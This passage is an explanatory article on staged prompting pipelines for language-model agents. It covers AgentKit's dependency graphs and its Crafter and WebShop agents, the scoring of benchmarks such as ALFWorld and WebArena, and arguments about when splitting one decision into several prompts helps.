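# Staged prompting pipelines for language-model agents: planning, acting and reflection as linked prompts

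## What is a staged prompting pipeline?

A staged prompting pipeline is a way of building an agent around a language model, which is a model that continues text. To choose each action, the agent runs several prompts in a predefined order instead of a single prompt. Each prompt has its own subtask, such as summarising the situation, setting intermediate targets, picking an action or looking for mistakes. Later prompts include the answers to earlier ones, and one of the last answers becomes the action. Researchers have built such agents for computer games, simulated households and websites. The design assumes that a language model does better on several narrow questions than on one broad one. However, every extra prompt takes computing time and can introduce an error.

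All of these agents, staged or not, run the same loop. An environment (the game, home or website) returns an observation, usually as text. The agent's code puts the observation into a prompt, the language model continues the prompt, and the code converts the continuation into an action such as a click. The environment then changes and returns a new observation. The language model inside an agent is its base model, and the prompts, memory and code around it are the scaffold. Evidence that a pipeline improves an agent should come from comparing agents that share a base model and differ only in scaffold.

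In *WebShop*, for example, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a simulated online shop and hired people to write instructions for it. One instruction is for a pair of black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent's first observation is a page with a search box. It then has to type a query, open a product, choose a colour, perhaps read the details to check the soles, and press the buy button.

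### One prompt per step

A single-prompt agent does any reasoning and picks its action in one model call per step. In the simplest version, the model outputs only an action. Another version uses chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning first. For example, an agent searching for shoes to wear in the rain might reason that they need to be waterproof, so its query should include "waterproof".

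The usual baseline is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which alternates written reasoning with actions. At step $t$, an ordinary agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of observations and past actions, and it draws its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An element of $L$, called a thought, does not change the environment or return an observation. The code appends it to the context, where it can influence everything the model writes afterwards. In long tasks, the model determines when a thought appears.

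Thoughts seemed to help a good deal. On ALFWorld, a set of household text games, the best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% of the test games, against 45% for the best of six action-only prompts (the ReAct average was 57%). On WebShop, ReAct had a success rate of 40%, against 30% for action-only prompting. Yao and colleagues also tried a version whose thoughts covered only the state of the environment and what remained to be done. Its best prompt reached 53% on ALFWorld, and it often misjudged when a subgoal (an intermediate target) was complete. This suggests that the content of the thoughts matters as well as their presence.

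*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on ALFWorld to the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resemble the test tasks, rather than to its interleaving of thoughts and actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, affected the results. If that is right, ReAct is not a fixed baseline, because a pipeline's margin over it depends partly on which examples the ReAct prompt contained.

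### Several prompts in a declared order

A staged pipeline replaces the single call with a set of stages. A stage is one prompt with one subtask, whose output the agent stores for other prompts to read. A dependency is a declared link through which one stage reads the output of another. The stages and their dependencies form a dependency graph, in which no stage depends on itself, directly or through others. Mathematicians call this a directed acyclic graph, and papers on agents often call the stages "nodes" or "modules". Because the graph has no cycles, the agent can always run the stages in an order that puts each one after the stages it reads from.

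The most important word in these definitions is "declared", which means that the designer, or code the designer wrote, decides which earlier answers go into each prompt. The stage that picks an action may receive the current plan and the current page but not the full history, whereas in a ReAct prompt the history normally accumulates.

Four kinds of stage turn up again and again. Suppose the shopping agent has opened the page of a promising sneaker at 74 dollars.

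1. The observation summary reduces the page to the facts that bear on the task: the price is low enough, black-and-blue is available, and there is no word on waterproofing.
2. Subgoal planning takes the summary and the shopper's instruction and produces intermediate targets, often with a completion criterion for each. The first might be "confirm that the shoe is waterproof", complete once the product details settle the matter.
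3. Action planning takes the first subgoal and the summary and produces something the website can execute, here a click on the product description.
4. Reflection judges past or proposed actions and records what went wrong. If the description reveals a suede shoe, the reflection might be that the search query left out "waterproof" and that the agent should go back and search again.

The planner is the stage or stages that set subgoals or list steps. The actor is the stage or stages that turn the plan and the observation into an environment action. Many pipelines also have a gate, a stage whose yes/no answer decides whether other stages run. For instance, while the subgoal about waterproofing is still open, a gate can skip the planner and let the actor reuse the stored plan. Replanning is revising the plan during the task in light of new observations.

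The rule against cycles applies only within a single pass through the graph, so reflection can revise an earlier plan without breaking it. The agent can store a reflection at one step and feed it to the planner at the next. This creates a loop across steps, but each pass still runs from start to finish. Designers can also choose where to place the reflection stage, so that it checks a proposed action before the click or reviews what the last twenty clicks achieved.

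### Designs that look similar

Groups of conversing agents also involve many model calls with different prompts, but the stages of a pipeline all serve one agent, and the dependency graph fixes which stages receive which outputs. *DeliveryBench* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a city for food couriers, has a multi-agent mode in which eight copies of an agent work in the same streets, alone or in teams. Each courier has its own position, battery and stream of actions. Teammates can hand over orders, recharge one another's scooters and send messages, which arise as the episode unfolds.

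Search over candidate plans is another related technique. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes it as generating a set of plans $P = p_1, \ldots, p_n$ for a task and then selecting one plan $p^*$ with a search procedure. The survey describes task decomposition as splitting a goal into subgoals $g_0, \ldots, g_n$ and then planning for each of them. A staged pipeline normally decomposes the task and carries a single plan forward. The distinction isn't strict, because one stage can list five possible actions and the next can choose among them, and the survey also treats its categories as overlapping.

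A staged pipeline is hardest to distinguish from one long internal chain of reasoning. A model can summarise, plan, propose and check within a single stretch of text before it outputs an action, and current reasoning models do much of this without a prompt that lays out the steps. The content may match a pipeline's stage for stage, but the code has less control over it. The model determines which steps to include and in what order, every sentence can draw on all the text before it, and the code has no separately stored summary or plan to pass on, withhold or correct. Whether the added control of a pipeline is worth several calls is an empirical question, and the answer can change with the base model.

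### A short lineage

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) gave people an interface for prompt chaining, in which the output of one or more steps becomes input to the next. In SayCan (2022), as Yao and colleagues describe it, a language model proposed actions for a robot and a second model re-ranked them according to the robot's visual surroundings. Inner Monologue (2022) added feedback from the environment to the robot's prompt. Reflexion (2023) made written self-criticism part of the agent, and Huang and colleagues class it with methods that reflect on failures and then refine the plan. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) arranged a fixed set of questions about a game into a dependency graph and used the final answer as the move. *AgentKit* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into a general toolkit whose graph can change while the agent runs. *AgentSpec* (Chen,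 Shen and colleagues, 2026) standardised the connections between modules so that researchers could exchange one module and hold the rest constant. This is similar to an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the change.

### The test environments and their scores

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. Hafner (2021) presented it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. It has 17 actions, a new map for every episode and 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. The player must also eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies. The game originally provides observations as images, but language-model agents usually receive text descriptions of them.

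The game gives a reward of +1 the first time an achievement occurs in an episode, −0.1 for each health point lost and +0.1 for each one regained. Health never exceeds nine points, so the total for an episode, rounded up, equals the number of achievements. The separate Crafter score is

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1,$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$. This is a geometric mean, with the ones there to keep a single zero from wiping out the whole score, and it favours breadth. Going from 0% to 1% on diamonds raises $1+S$ by about 3.2%, while going from 90% to 95% on wood raises it by about 0.2%. Human experts average a score of 50.5% and a reward of 14.3.

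The score is less reliable when it is calculated from few episodes. Hafner calculates success rates over all the episodes in a million steps of training, including the clumsy early ones. *AgentKit* calculates the score from three games, so a single lucky unlock counts as a 33% success rate. The average reward is a steadier measure for pipelines.

WebShop holds 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. The reward depends on the purchase:

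$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price condition met (0 or 1)}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}.$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. The sneaker request has four requirements: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. A waterproof black-and-blue sneaker at 74 dollars with a hard sole meets three of them, so its reward is 3/4. The task score is the average reward times 100, so this sneaker contributes 75 points to that average. The success rate counts only purchases with $r = 1$, which excludes it. Human experts reached a task score of 82.1 and a success rate of 59.6%.

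The two household environments, ALFRED and ALFWorld, are easy to confuse. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) tests agents on seven types of chore in simulated rooms, where they see first-person images and make small movements such as turning left. Task success requires every condition of the goal to hold at the end, while goal-condition success gives partial credit. Putting a hot potato slice on the counter involves four conditions, and an agent that slices the potato but moves a cold slice to the counter meets two of them and gets 50%. Path-weighted versions multiply either measure by $L^*/\max(L^*, \hat{L})$, where $L^*$ is the length of an expert demonstration and $\hat{L}$ is the length of the agent's attempt, so taking twice as long as the expert halves the credit. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns six of the chore types into text games with commands such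 as "go to" and "heat", and the usual test is 134 games in unfamiliar rooms. Because ALFWorld removes most of the seeing and steering, its results mainly measure planning and keeping track of objects.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working websites hosted on the researchers' own servers. Its 812 tasks cover an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop-management system and supporting tools such as a map. An automatic evaluator checks the final answer or the state of the site, not the exact steps the agent took. Humans completed 78% of the tasks. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 of these tasks, with 30 repaired by hand and those that span several websites left out.

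These evaluators make enough mistakes to distort agents' scores. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three different agents had all failed and found that about 134 had a faulty annotation or check, which would limit even a perfect agent to a score of around 80%. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the failed runs of GPT-5.5 agents in four set-ups. In each set-up, the evaluator had wrongly rejected 9 to 14 successful runs, lowering the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Because the audit covered only failed runs, it could only raise scores. A gap of three or four points between two agents on this test is weak evidence by itself that one is better. A later release, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and deterministic checks, and is used in studies including *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*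 (2026).

DeliveryBench mainly measures net profit per hour rather than whether an agent solves a task. The agent acts as a courier who accepts orders, travels, keeps food fresh and pays for things like recharging or vehicle rental, often over more than a hundred actions. Mao and colleagues run episodes of two virtual hours on nine city maps, while Chen and colleagues use a one-hour version, so figures from the two studies are not strictly comparable. Profit also has no natural maximum, and when a weak agent earns close to zero, a modest gain in money is a very large percentage increase.

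## How does a pipeline turn one observation into one action?

AgentKit is a useful example because Wu and colleagues published the prompts and dependencies of two agents they built with it, one for Crafter and one for WebShop.

Text reaches a stage either through a declared dependency on a stage that ran earlier in the same pass or from a database that all stages share. The database holds the task, the instruction manual, the current observation and anything the agent should remember from one pass to the next, such as its plan.

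### Inside one stage

The designer gives each stage a prompt and a list of dependencies. When the stage's turn comes, the code composes a full prompt, sends it to the language model and processes the answer. Wu and colleagues write the composed prompt for stage $v$ as

$$C_v = \text{concat}\left(DB[\text{query}],\ \{O_d \mid d \in D\},\ q_v\right).$$

Here $q_v$ is the designer's prompt for the stage, $D$ is the set of stages it depends on, and $O_d$ is the output of stage $d$ in that set. $DB[\text{query}]$ is what the prompt retrieves from the database, and concat joins the pieces into one text. For a stage without dependencies, such as one that reads the raw observation, the middle term is empty and the stage works from the database alone.

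The software is slightly more complicated than the formula. According to AgentKit's documentation, a dependency enters the new prompt as a question-and-answer pair, so the model receives the earlier stage's instructions as well as its answer. Database values can also fill placeholders in the prompt's text. For example, in one Crafter prompt, the code inserts a subgoal stored by an earlier pass, and the model has to confirm that it is still accurate.

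The model answers in plain text. An optional operation called "after-query" converts the answer into something the code can use, often JSON (a text format with named fields). The code checks for the required fields, stores the parsed result as $O_v$ and updates the database if necessary. If the format is wrong, the code sends the model an error message and tries again, up to three times according to AgentKit's documentation. When an answer contains several JSON objects, the code uses the last one, so the model can reason first.

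This check covers only the form of the answer. An answer that lists a failed action as successful still has all the right fields, so it passes the check and later stages use it as fact.

Each stage also has its own function for calling a model, so different stages can use different models. The Crafter agent uses GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, which makes it harder to compare with an agent that uses one model throughout.

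### Finding the order

A shopping agent might have four stages. "Summary" condenses the page and doesn't depend on the other stages. "Subgoal" uses the summary to set the next target. "Check" uses the summary to check whether the last click worked. "Action" uses the outputs of both "Subgoal" and "Check".

AgentKit orders the stages with Kahn's 1962 algorithm. The code counts how many of each stage's dependencies have yet to run. Stages with a count of zero go on a ready list. The code takes one stage off the list, runs it and subtracts one from the count of every stage that depends on it. Any stage whose count drops to zero joins the list, and the process ends when the list is empty.

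| Stage that has just run | Count for subgoal | Count for check | Count for action | Ready list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Summary |
| Summary | 0 | 0 | 2 | Subgoal, check |
| Subgoal | done | 0 | 1 | Check |
| Check | done | done | 0 | Action |
| Action | done | done | done | Empty |

The practical reason for the ban on cycles is that if two stages depended on each other, neither count could reach zero and neither stage would ever run.

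The check could just as well have run before the subgoal, since neither stage uses the other's output. Python's standard library includes a sorter of this type, and its documentation gives an example with a graph of the same shape, where the equivalent of "check" comes first. The two stages could even run at the same time, which Python's sorter supports, but the algorithm that Wu and colleagues describe runs one stage at a time.

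A dependency makes one stage run after another and puts the earlier stage's output into the later stage's prompt. The example in AgentKit's *Getting Started* shows that these two effects are distinct. Its first stage lists the pros and cons of using language-model agents in games, the second outlines an essay on such agents, and the third writes the essay. The outline depends on the list and the essay depends on the outline, so the order is already fixed. The example also links the list directly to the essay. This link does not change the order, but without it the essay prompt would include the outline and not the list.

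A link can also make one stage run before another without passing on the first stage's output. The AgentKit documentation describes this as an order-only link. Gates often need this kind of link.

### Changing the graph for one pass

The designer of the shopping agent may want to reuse the old subgoal unless the check finds a problem. The *Dynamic Components* page of AgentKit's documentation includes code for a gate like this. The code prompts the model to judge whether the plan needs an update, and skips a list of planner stages unless the answer contains "yes". An unclear answer therefore leaves the old plan in place.

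When a stage is skipped, later prompts use its output from an earlier pass. If the planner is skipped, for example, the action stage receives an older subgoal. Trying to skip a stage that has never run raises an error because there is no output to reuse, so the planner has to run at least once before a gate can skip it. All such changes to the graph are undone after one pass.

In the four-stage example, though, this gate might not work. If the subgoal stage runs before the check, the check's result comes too late to save anything, and AgentKit rejects changes to stages that have already run in the current pass. An order-only link from the check to the subgoal stage prevents this by making the check run first.

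The code can also add a stage. Wu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a stage that checks whether another road user poses a collision risk. If one does, the code adds a stage that adjusts the route. The code also has to specify which stages the new one takes input from and which stages it should send its output to. Otherwise, the adjusted route would not reach the driving decision.

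Changing the graph partway through a pass can cause errors that a fixed graph avoids. Suppose stage F depends on A and C, which do not depend on each other, and the code then tries to make A depend on C. This works if A has not run yet. If A has already run, its prompt lacked C's output, and AgentKit raises an error. The same code may therefore work or fail depending on the order in which the stages run, which the original dependencies did not fix. Designers can still build a loop by repeatedly adding stages to the end of a chain, but they have to make sure that it stops.

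### The Crafter agent

In Crafter, the agent receives a text description of the game at each step and outputs an action and the number of times to repeat it. The description covers the four neighbouring squares, the two closest objects of each kind, the player's vital signs and the remaining achievements. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the player has one health point out of nine, a zombie on either side, a table five steps away, and some coal and iron in the inventory.

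The agent also has an instruction manual that lists the requirements of each action and achievement. Its text comes from the source files of Hafner's paper on Crafter, which wasn't meant to teach the game. The manual omits quantities. For example, it lists wood in the inventory as a requirement for placing a table, but not how much wood.

The published list for this agent contains 27 prompts.

Four stages turn the description into separate records of nearby objects, inventory, vital signs and recent changes. In a fifth, the model works out how the last action should have changed the game, decides whether it succeeded and, if it failed, looks for a cause. Another stage goes through every action in the manual and notes whether the game currently allows it, what might block it and whether it would unlock a new achievement.

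The agent keeps three short summaries of every step, covering the observation, the plan and the reasoning behind it, and the action. The action summary includes a yes/no field for success and a one-sentence cause of any failure. The prompt list has two prompts for the observation summary, one of them for the vital signs.

**Reflection.** The agent then looks back over the last 25 steps. If $M$ is a call to the language model, the output at step $T$ is

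$$O_{\text{reflect}}^{T} = M\left(\text{concat}\left(\left\{\text{concat}\left(O_{\text{s-obs}}^{t}, O_{\text{s-plan}}^{t}, O_{\text{s-action}}^{t}\right) \mid t \in (T-25, T]\right\},\ q_{\text{reflect}}\right)\right).$$

The three terms inside the inner brackets are the summaries of observation, plan and action at step $t$. The range formally includes the current step, but the plan summary for that step cannot exist yet, because the stage that writes it depends on the reflection. The reflection prompt combines the summaries of past steps with the full current records. The model must summarise the player's path and assess progress towards the top subgoal, without making predictions. In two more stages, the model looks for unexpected events and for mistakes, and it can propose changes to the subgoals in response.

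**Choosing a challenge.** The model names three high-level challenges, such as finding food or gathering resources, and scores each out of five for urgency and for convenience. It then picks one based on the scores and the overall aim of the game. This means a starving player can switch from collecting iron to eating, even if the iron plan is going well.

**The gate.** In the first prompt, the model explains how to approach the challenge and checks whether the current subgoal still fits it and is not yet complete. If either condition fails, the model sketches a new plan. A second prompt turns this discussion into seven yes/no answers about unexpected events, mistakes, planned corrections, confusion, completion of the top subgoal, a change of subgoal and replanning. The rule that combines these answers into one decision is in the code, not the prompt.

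If the plan needs no update, the agent goes straight to the actor. Wu and colleagues report that this saves more than a third of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Based on the published list, this shortcut appears to skip seven of the 27 prompts. The description, reflection and challenge stages must still run because the gate depends on their answers.

The published dependencies have the same gap as the four-stage example. The gate and the stage that writes subgoals both depend on the plan sketch, but the subgoal stage does not depend on the gate, so Kahn's algorithm could run the subgoal stage first. The code needs an order-only link or some other arrangement to run the gate first.

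**Subgoals.** When the gate triggers an update, the model lists three subgoals, the most important first. Each needs a measurable completion criterion, with numbers where possible, such as "collect two wood" rather than "prepare for crafting". The code stores the top subgoal, its criterion and a short guide, and inserts them into the placeholders in later prompts. One other stage compares the subgoal with the manual and lists any missing details, and another writes up to three questions to help the player think about the subgoal concretely.

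**Skills.** The agent sorts its subgoals into reusable types, which Wu and colleagues call skills. For each top subgoal, the model looks for a suitable skill in a library and creates one if nothing fits. One library had seven entries: navigating to a location, collecting a resource, placing an object, crafting an item, using a furnace, interacting with an entity and resting. The library is modeled on that of Voyager, a Minecraft agent whose skills are pieces of code. In AgentKit, a skill is a name with a description, parameters and a written guide, so selecting a skill does not execute it.

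The skills also organise the agent's longer memory. After every three steps under a skill, a feedback stage reads the summaries of all the steps so far under that skill:

$$O_{\text{feed}}^{T} = M\left(\text{concat}\left(\left\{\text{concat}\left(O_{\text{s-obs}}^{t}, O_{\text{s-plan}}^{t}, O_{\text{s-action}}^{t}\right) \mid s^{t}=s \land t \leq T\right\},\ q_{\text{feed}}\right)\right).$$

The condition $s^t = s$ selects the steps at which the agent was using skill $s$, and $t \leq T$ includes steps as far back as the start of the game. An agent that last collected wood 200 steps ago can therefore still benefit from that experience, which the 25-step reflection no longer covers. Both the planner and the actor receive the feedback. This stage is the hardest part of the agent to assess because its prompt is not on the published list.

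**Unknown and learned facts.** Two more stages maintain a list of what the agent needs to know and a knowledge base of what it has learned. One stage compares the last two observations with the list of unknowns to identify learned facts. A fact counts as learned only if it is precise, is not a guess, is missing from the manual and stays true for the rest of the game. The other stage adds new unknowns when the current subgoal requires information that neither the manual nor the knowledge base contains. The language model makes all these judgements, so their reliability depends on the model.

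Wu and colleagues published a knowledge base with 41 entries. Many are useful, such as "Trees block movement." Three entries record in slightly different words that moving does not use up energy, even though the prompt for new unknowns includes a novelty check. One entry lists the wrong number of stones needed for a pickaxe.

**The actor** turns the subgoal into an action in four stages. In the first, the model puts the game so far into a table and assesses the risks and benefits of each allowed action. In the second, it decides whether the previous short-term plan still applies. Each plan has a target, criteria for its relevance and an expiry condition, so the actor can drop an outdated plan without changing the subgoal. In the third, the model writes a sequence of actions of at most six steps. In the fourth, it extracts the first action and the number of repeats, and notes whether hazards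 are nearby.

Only the first action in the sequence goes to the game. If the sequence is "move west three times, then collect wood", the agent moves west three times and then starts a new pass with a new observation. The rest of the plan may remain in the database, but the agent doesn't have to follow it.

The actor also relies on the database in a way that its dependencies do not show. The third stage receives the short-term plan through placeholders, but does not list the second stage as a dependency. The dependency graph therefore omits this link, and Kahn's algorithm does not use it when ordering the stages. If the third stage ran too early, it would use the plan from the previous pass without raising an error.

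### Building a table with one piece of wood

Wu and colleagues trace the agent's actions at the start of one game, where it needs a table but the manual does not specify how much material a table requires.

At step 0, the player has nothing. The agent chooses resource collection as its challenge, and its subgoal is to move toward a tree. It reaches the tree at step 6. In the reflection and planning stages, the agent recognises that the subgoal is complete and plans to collect wood and place a table. It also finds that the manual does not specify how much wood a table takes, so it adds this to the list of unknowns.

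At step 8, the agent tries to place a table with one piece of wood, without knowing how much a table requires, and fails. The stages that judge the last action detect the failure by comparing the expected observation with the actual one, which shows no table. They then look for a cause. The manual's stated requirement offers little help, because the player did have wood. But the amount of wood needed for a table is already on the list of unknowns, so the agent infers that it had too little.

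The planner proposes gathering more wood before trying again. By step 11, the player has a table, and the agent records in its knowledge base that a table takes two pieces of wood. It also learns that each collecting action yields one piece.

Without the failed attempt, the agent would have had less evidence of how much wood the table needs. Success with five pieces, for example, would prove only that five are enough. The stage that records changes could still show the exact amount, since its prompt requires exact changes to the inventory, and a drop from five to three would mean the table used two pieces. An agent that kept only a sentence such as "the table is now in place" would lose this information.

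The long-term feedback from the same opening is less impressive. It identifies failed movements and a shortage of resources, and advises the agent to "ensure flat ground before movement" and "prioritize wood collection". The manual already lists flat ground as a requirement for every movement, so the feedback added no new fact, though it may still have been useful as a reminder.

The designers chose this one game to illustrate their agent. It shows that the stages can work together as intended, with the list of unknowns guiding the diagnosis and the diagnosis changing the plan. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether a single prompt with the same history would also have concluded that the table needed more wood. The agent's average results in Crafter, which come later, are better evidence of its overall performance.

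### Six stages for a shopping site

The WebShop agent is a much smaller version of the same design. It has no skill library, knowledge base or gate, so all six stages run at every step. Wu and colleagues list these dependencies:

| Stage | Depends on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `obs` | None | Products and clickable elements on the page |
| `task_filter` | `obs` | How well each product matches the instruction |
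| `actor_sketch` | `obs`, `task_filter` | A table of the browsing history and an updated plan |
| `action` | `actor_sketch` | One search or click, with its target |
| `summary_obs` | `task_filter` | One sentence on the best match |
| `summary_actor_plan` | `actor_sketch`, `action` | One sentence on the plan and one on the reasoning |

The agent receives a short manual instead of worked examples of shopping trips. The manual tells it to try to buy something within 25 steps and to accept any product that matches at least 80% of the task. It also explains that the search engine treats a query as a loose collection of words and that queries shouldn't include prices. Reflection is now just part of `actor_sketch`, where the model decides whether to continue the plan from the previous step.

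This example uses the earlier request for soft-soled, waterproof, black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars, with an invented page and invented model answers. The agent has opened the page for a 74-dollar cushioned sneaker. The page offers grey or black-and-blue, with neither selected, and has buttons for the description, the reviews and the purchase. It doesn't mention waterproofing.

1. `obs` lists the sneaker, its price, its cushioned sole, the two colours and the three buttons.
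2. `task_filter` compares the sneaker with the four requirements. The price and sole match, the colour is not yet selected, and there is no evidence of waterproofing. With equal weights, that is two out of four, or 50%. The prompt also calls for an estimate that leaves out options the shopper can select, which gives two out of three, or 67%. A third estimate weights the requirements by importance and comes to 40%, because waterproofing matters most. The overall match is the highest of the three, 67%.
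3. `actor_sketch` puts the earlier search and click into a table. Since 67% is below the threshold, the plan is to read the description, then select black-and-blue and buy if the shoe is waterproof. If it isn't, the agent should search again.
4. `action` produces a click with the description button as its target.
5. `summary_obs` records that the sneaker matches on price and sole but that waterproofing is unconfirmed.
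6. `summary_actor_plan` records the intention to check the description and the reason for it.

The code sends the click to the website, which returns the description, and the next pass begins. The two summaries did not affect this click. Their natural use, as in the Crafter agent, is in the history given to later passes.

The dependencies again affect what each stage can see. `action` has to name something the agent can click, but it depends only on `actor_sketch`, not on the list of clickable elements. If the sketch refers to "the product details" and the button is labeled "Description", the model may have to guess, unless the code also supplies the page from the database. A direct link from `obs` to `action` would put the exact labels in the prompt without changing the order.

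The matching rule can also report a full match before the agent has selected every required option. Suppose the description confirms that the shoe is waterproof. The estimate without selectable options rises to three out of three, so the overall match is 100% even though the agent still hasn't selected a colour. If it buys the shoe then, the colour does not count as a match and WebShop's reward is 3/4. The rule makes sense on a page of search results, where the colours are not yet visible and a strict count would reject good products. On a product page, `actor_sketch` has to make sure that the agent selects the right option.

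The 80% threshold favours WebShop's average reward over its success rate, because a product that misses one of five equally weighted requirements still passes. Wu and colleagues report this agent's result as average reward.

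## Why divide one decision into several prompts, and what should each prompt read?

Dividing a decision into several prompts gives each call a smaller task, which usually makes a good answer more likely. It may also give each call less information, and missing information can make a good answer impossible. A typical pipeline changes both at once, so experiments often don't separate the two effects.

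### The case for smaller prompts

The simplest argument for splitting a prompt is that models follow a few instructions better than many. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules about keywords to include. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of rules, then declined sharply. This supports splitting a prompt with hundreds of instructions, but is weaker evidence for splitting one with eight.

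The difficulty of the jobs matters as well as their number. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several of them in one prompt without changing them. With ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, probably because models reason less about each question when there are more of them. With $k$ questions, the reasoning per question shrank to roughly $k^{m}$ of its usual length. The median $m$ across models and datasets was −0.54, which leaves about 29% at ten questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning and held up on two datasets that needed little.

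By this logic, a separate call is more useful for a planner than for a stage that lists the buttons on a page. But the questions in this experiment were unrelated. In an agent, summarising the page may already do part of the planner's work, so combining the two could hurt performance less.

Another argument for a pipeline is that it enforces a procedure. A model given a single prompt can skip a required step, but a pipeline's code makes a call for every step, so the model has to give some answer to each. This was a main motive for AgentKit. Wu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must follow its safety rules strictly while adapting to the situation. They also cite earlier work in which agents with chain-of-thought prompting started the Tower of Hanoi puzzle well and then got worse. Ordinary program code could enforce the procedure too, but it needs special interfaces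 and often many code examples, whereas a designer can write prompts in plain language.

Enforcement ensures that the model answers, but the answer may be poor. In a game log from SPRING, the Crafter agent that preceded AgentKit, the model must judge in one prompt whether its last action, making a wooden sword, succeeded. It answers that it cannot tell, although the observation shows an empty inventory.

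Stages can also separate strategy from detail. The shopping agent has to remember that the shoe must be waterproof and also click something that exists on the page. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* that a language model is suited to judging progress towards a goal, while program code is better suited to checking whether the environment allows an action, because that often depends on a strict rule.

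One agent has separate components for progress guidance and rule checking. Using GPT-4o on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, it solved 76.9% with neither component, 85.8% with only the guidance, 90.3% with only the rule checker and 94.8% with both. Adding the checker to the guidance cut the share of invalid actions from 26.3% to 11.8%, and adding the guidance to the checker shortened the average attempt from 20.3 steps to 14.6. These results fit the idea that the two components fix different problems. However, both contain lessons from 50 training tasks, so the gain does not come from the division alone.

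Separate outputs are also easier to inspect. A designer can read each stage's answer to look for the one that went wrong, and the code can check a proposed action before it reaches the environment. On a subset of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Wen and colleagues compared rules written as Python functions with rules written into the prompt. The agent solved 47 tasks with the functions, 42 with the prompt rules and 44 with no rules. They attribute the lower score with prompt rules to the agent becoming too cautious. The differences are only a few tasks, but they suggest that telling a model about a constraint doesn't replace checking its output.

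*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps so that the code can correct errors at each one and discard answers whose form suggests a mistake. The paper also acknowledges that every step is another place to fail. If nine stages were each right 98% of the time and any error were fatal, the pass would succeed only 83% of the time, so the checks have to catch more errors than the extra steps add.

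### When splitting reduces error

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. They treat a task as a choice among many answers, where the error rate grows as a power of the number of options. A series of smaller choices can then have a lower total error than one large choice, but splitting increases the error if the number of options in each small choice is below a threshold. Above that threshold, there is a best number of steps, and adding more cannot reduce the error further.

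A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the error rate for a choice among $n$ options is $c\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ is small. A direct choice among 100 options has an error rate of $10c$. Choosing one of ten groups and then one of the ten options in it has an error rate of about $2c\sqrt{10}$, or $6.3c$, so splitting helps. With nine options, the direct choice has an error rate of $3c$, while two choices among three have a combined error rate of about $3.5c$, so splitting makes errors more likely.

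By this reasoning, Crafter's 17 actions would hardly justify a long pipeline. But the agent could be seen as choosing among plans, which far outnumber actions. Whether the pipeline is justified therefore depends on whether its stages divide that choice into smaller ones. *AgentKit*'s Crafter agent chooses a challenge, then subgoals, then an action, which is close to the series of smaller choices in the theory. A stage that only describes the inventory does not narrow the choice in the same way.

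*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three ways extra reasoning steps can increase error: the subtasks may not match the problem, the answers may be noisy, and the reasoning may continue for too long. One of its remedies is a fixed template for dividing the task. A pipeline is such a template, so it can prevent the model from choosing bad subtasks, but only if the designer has chosen good ones.

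### What a later stage cannot recover

Suppose the product page offers grey sneakers for 74 dollars and black-and-blue ones for 95. A summary might read "colours: grey, black-and-blue; prices: 74 and 95 dollars", which is accurate but omits which price belongs to which colour. If the action stage reads only this summary, no model can work out that the right colour is over the 90-dollar limit.

The general principle is the data-processing inequality: processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to agents that pass messages. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message written from that context. Then

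$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof is intuitive. Anyone who has the full context could write the same message and then answer from it in the same way. The best possible answer from the full context is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible answer from the message.

This does not count against a pipeline whose later stages also read the original observation. A stage that reads both has

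$$I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C),$$

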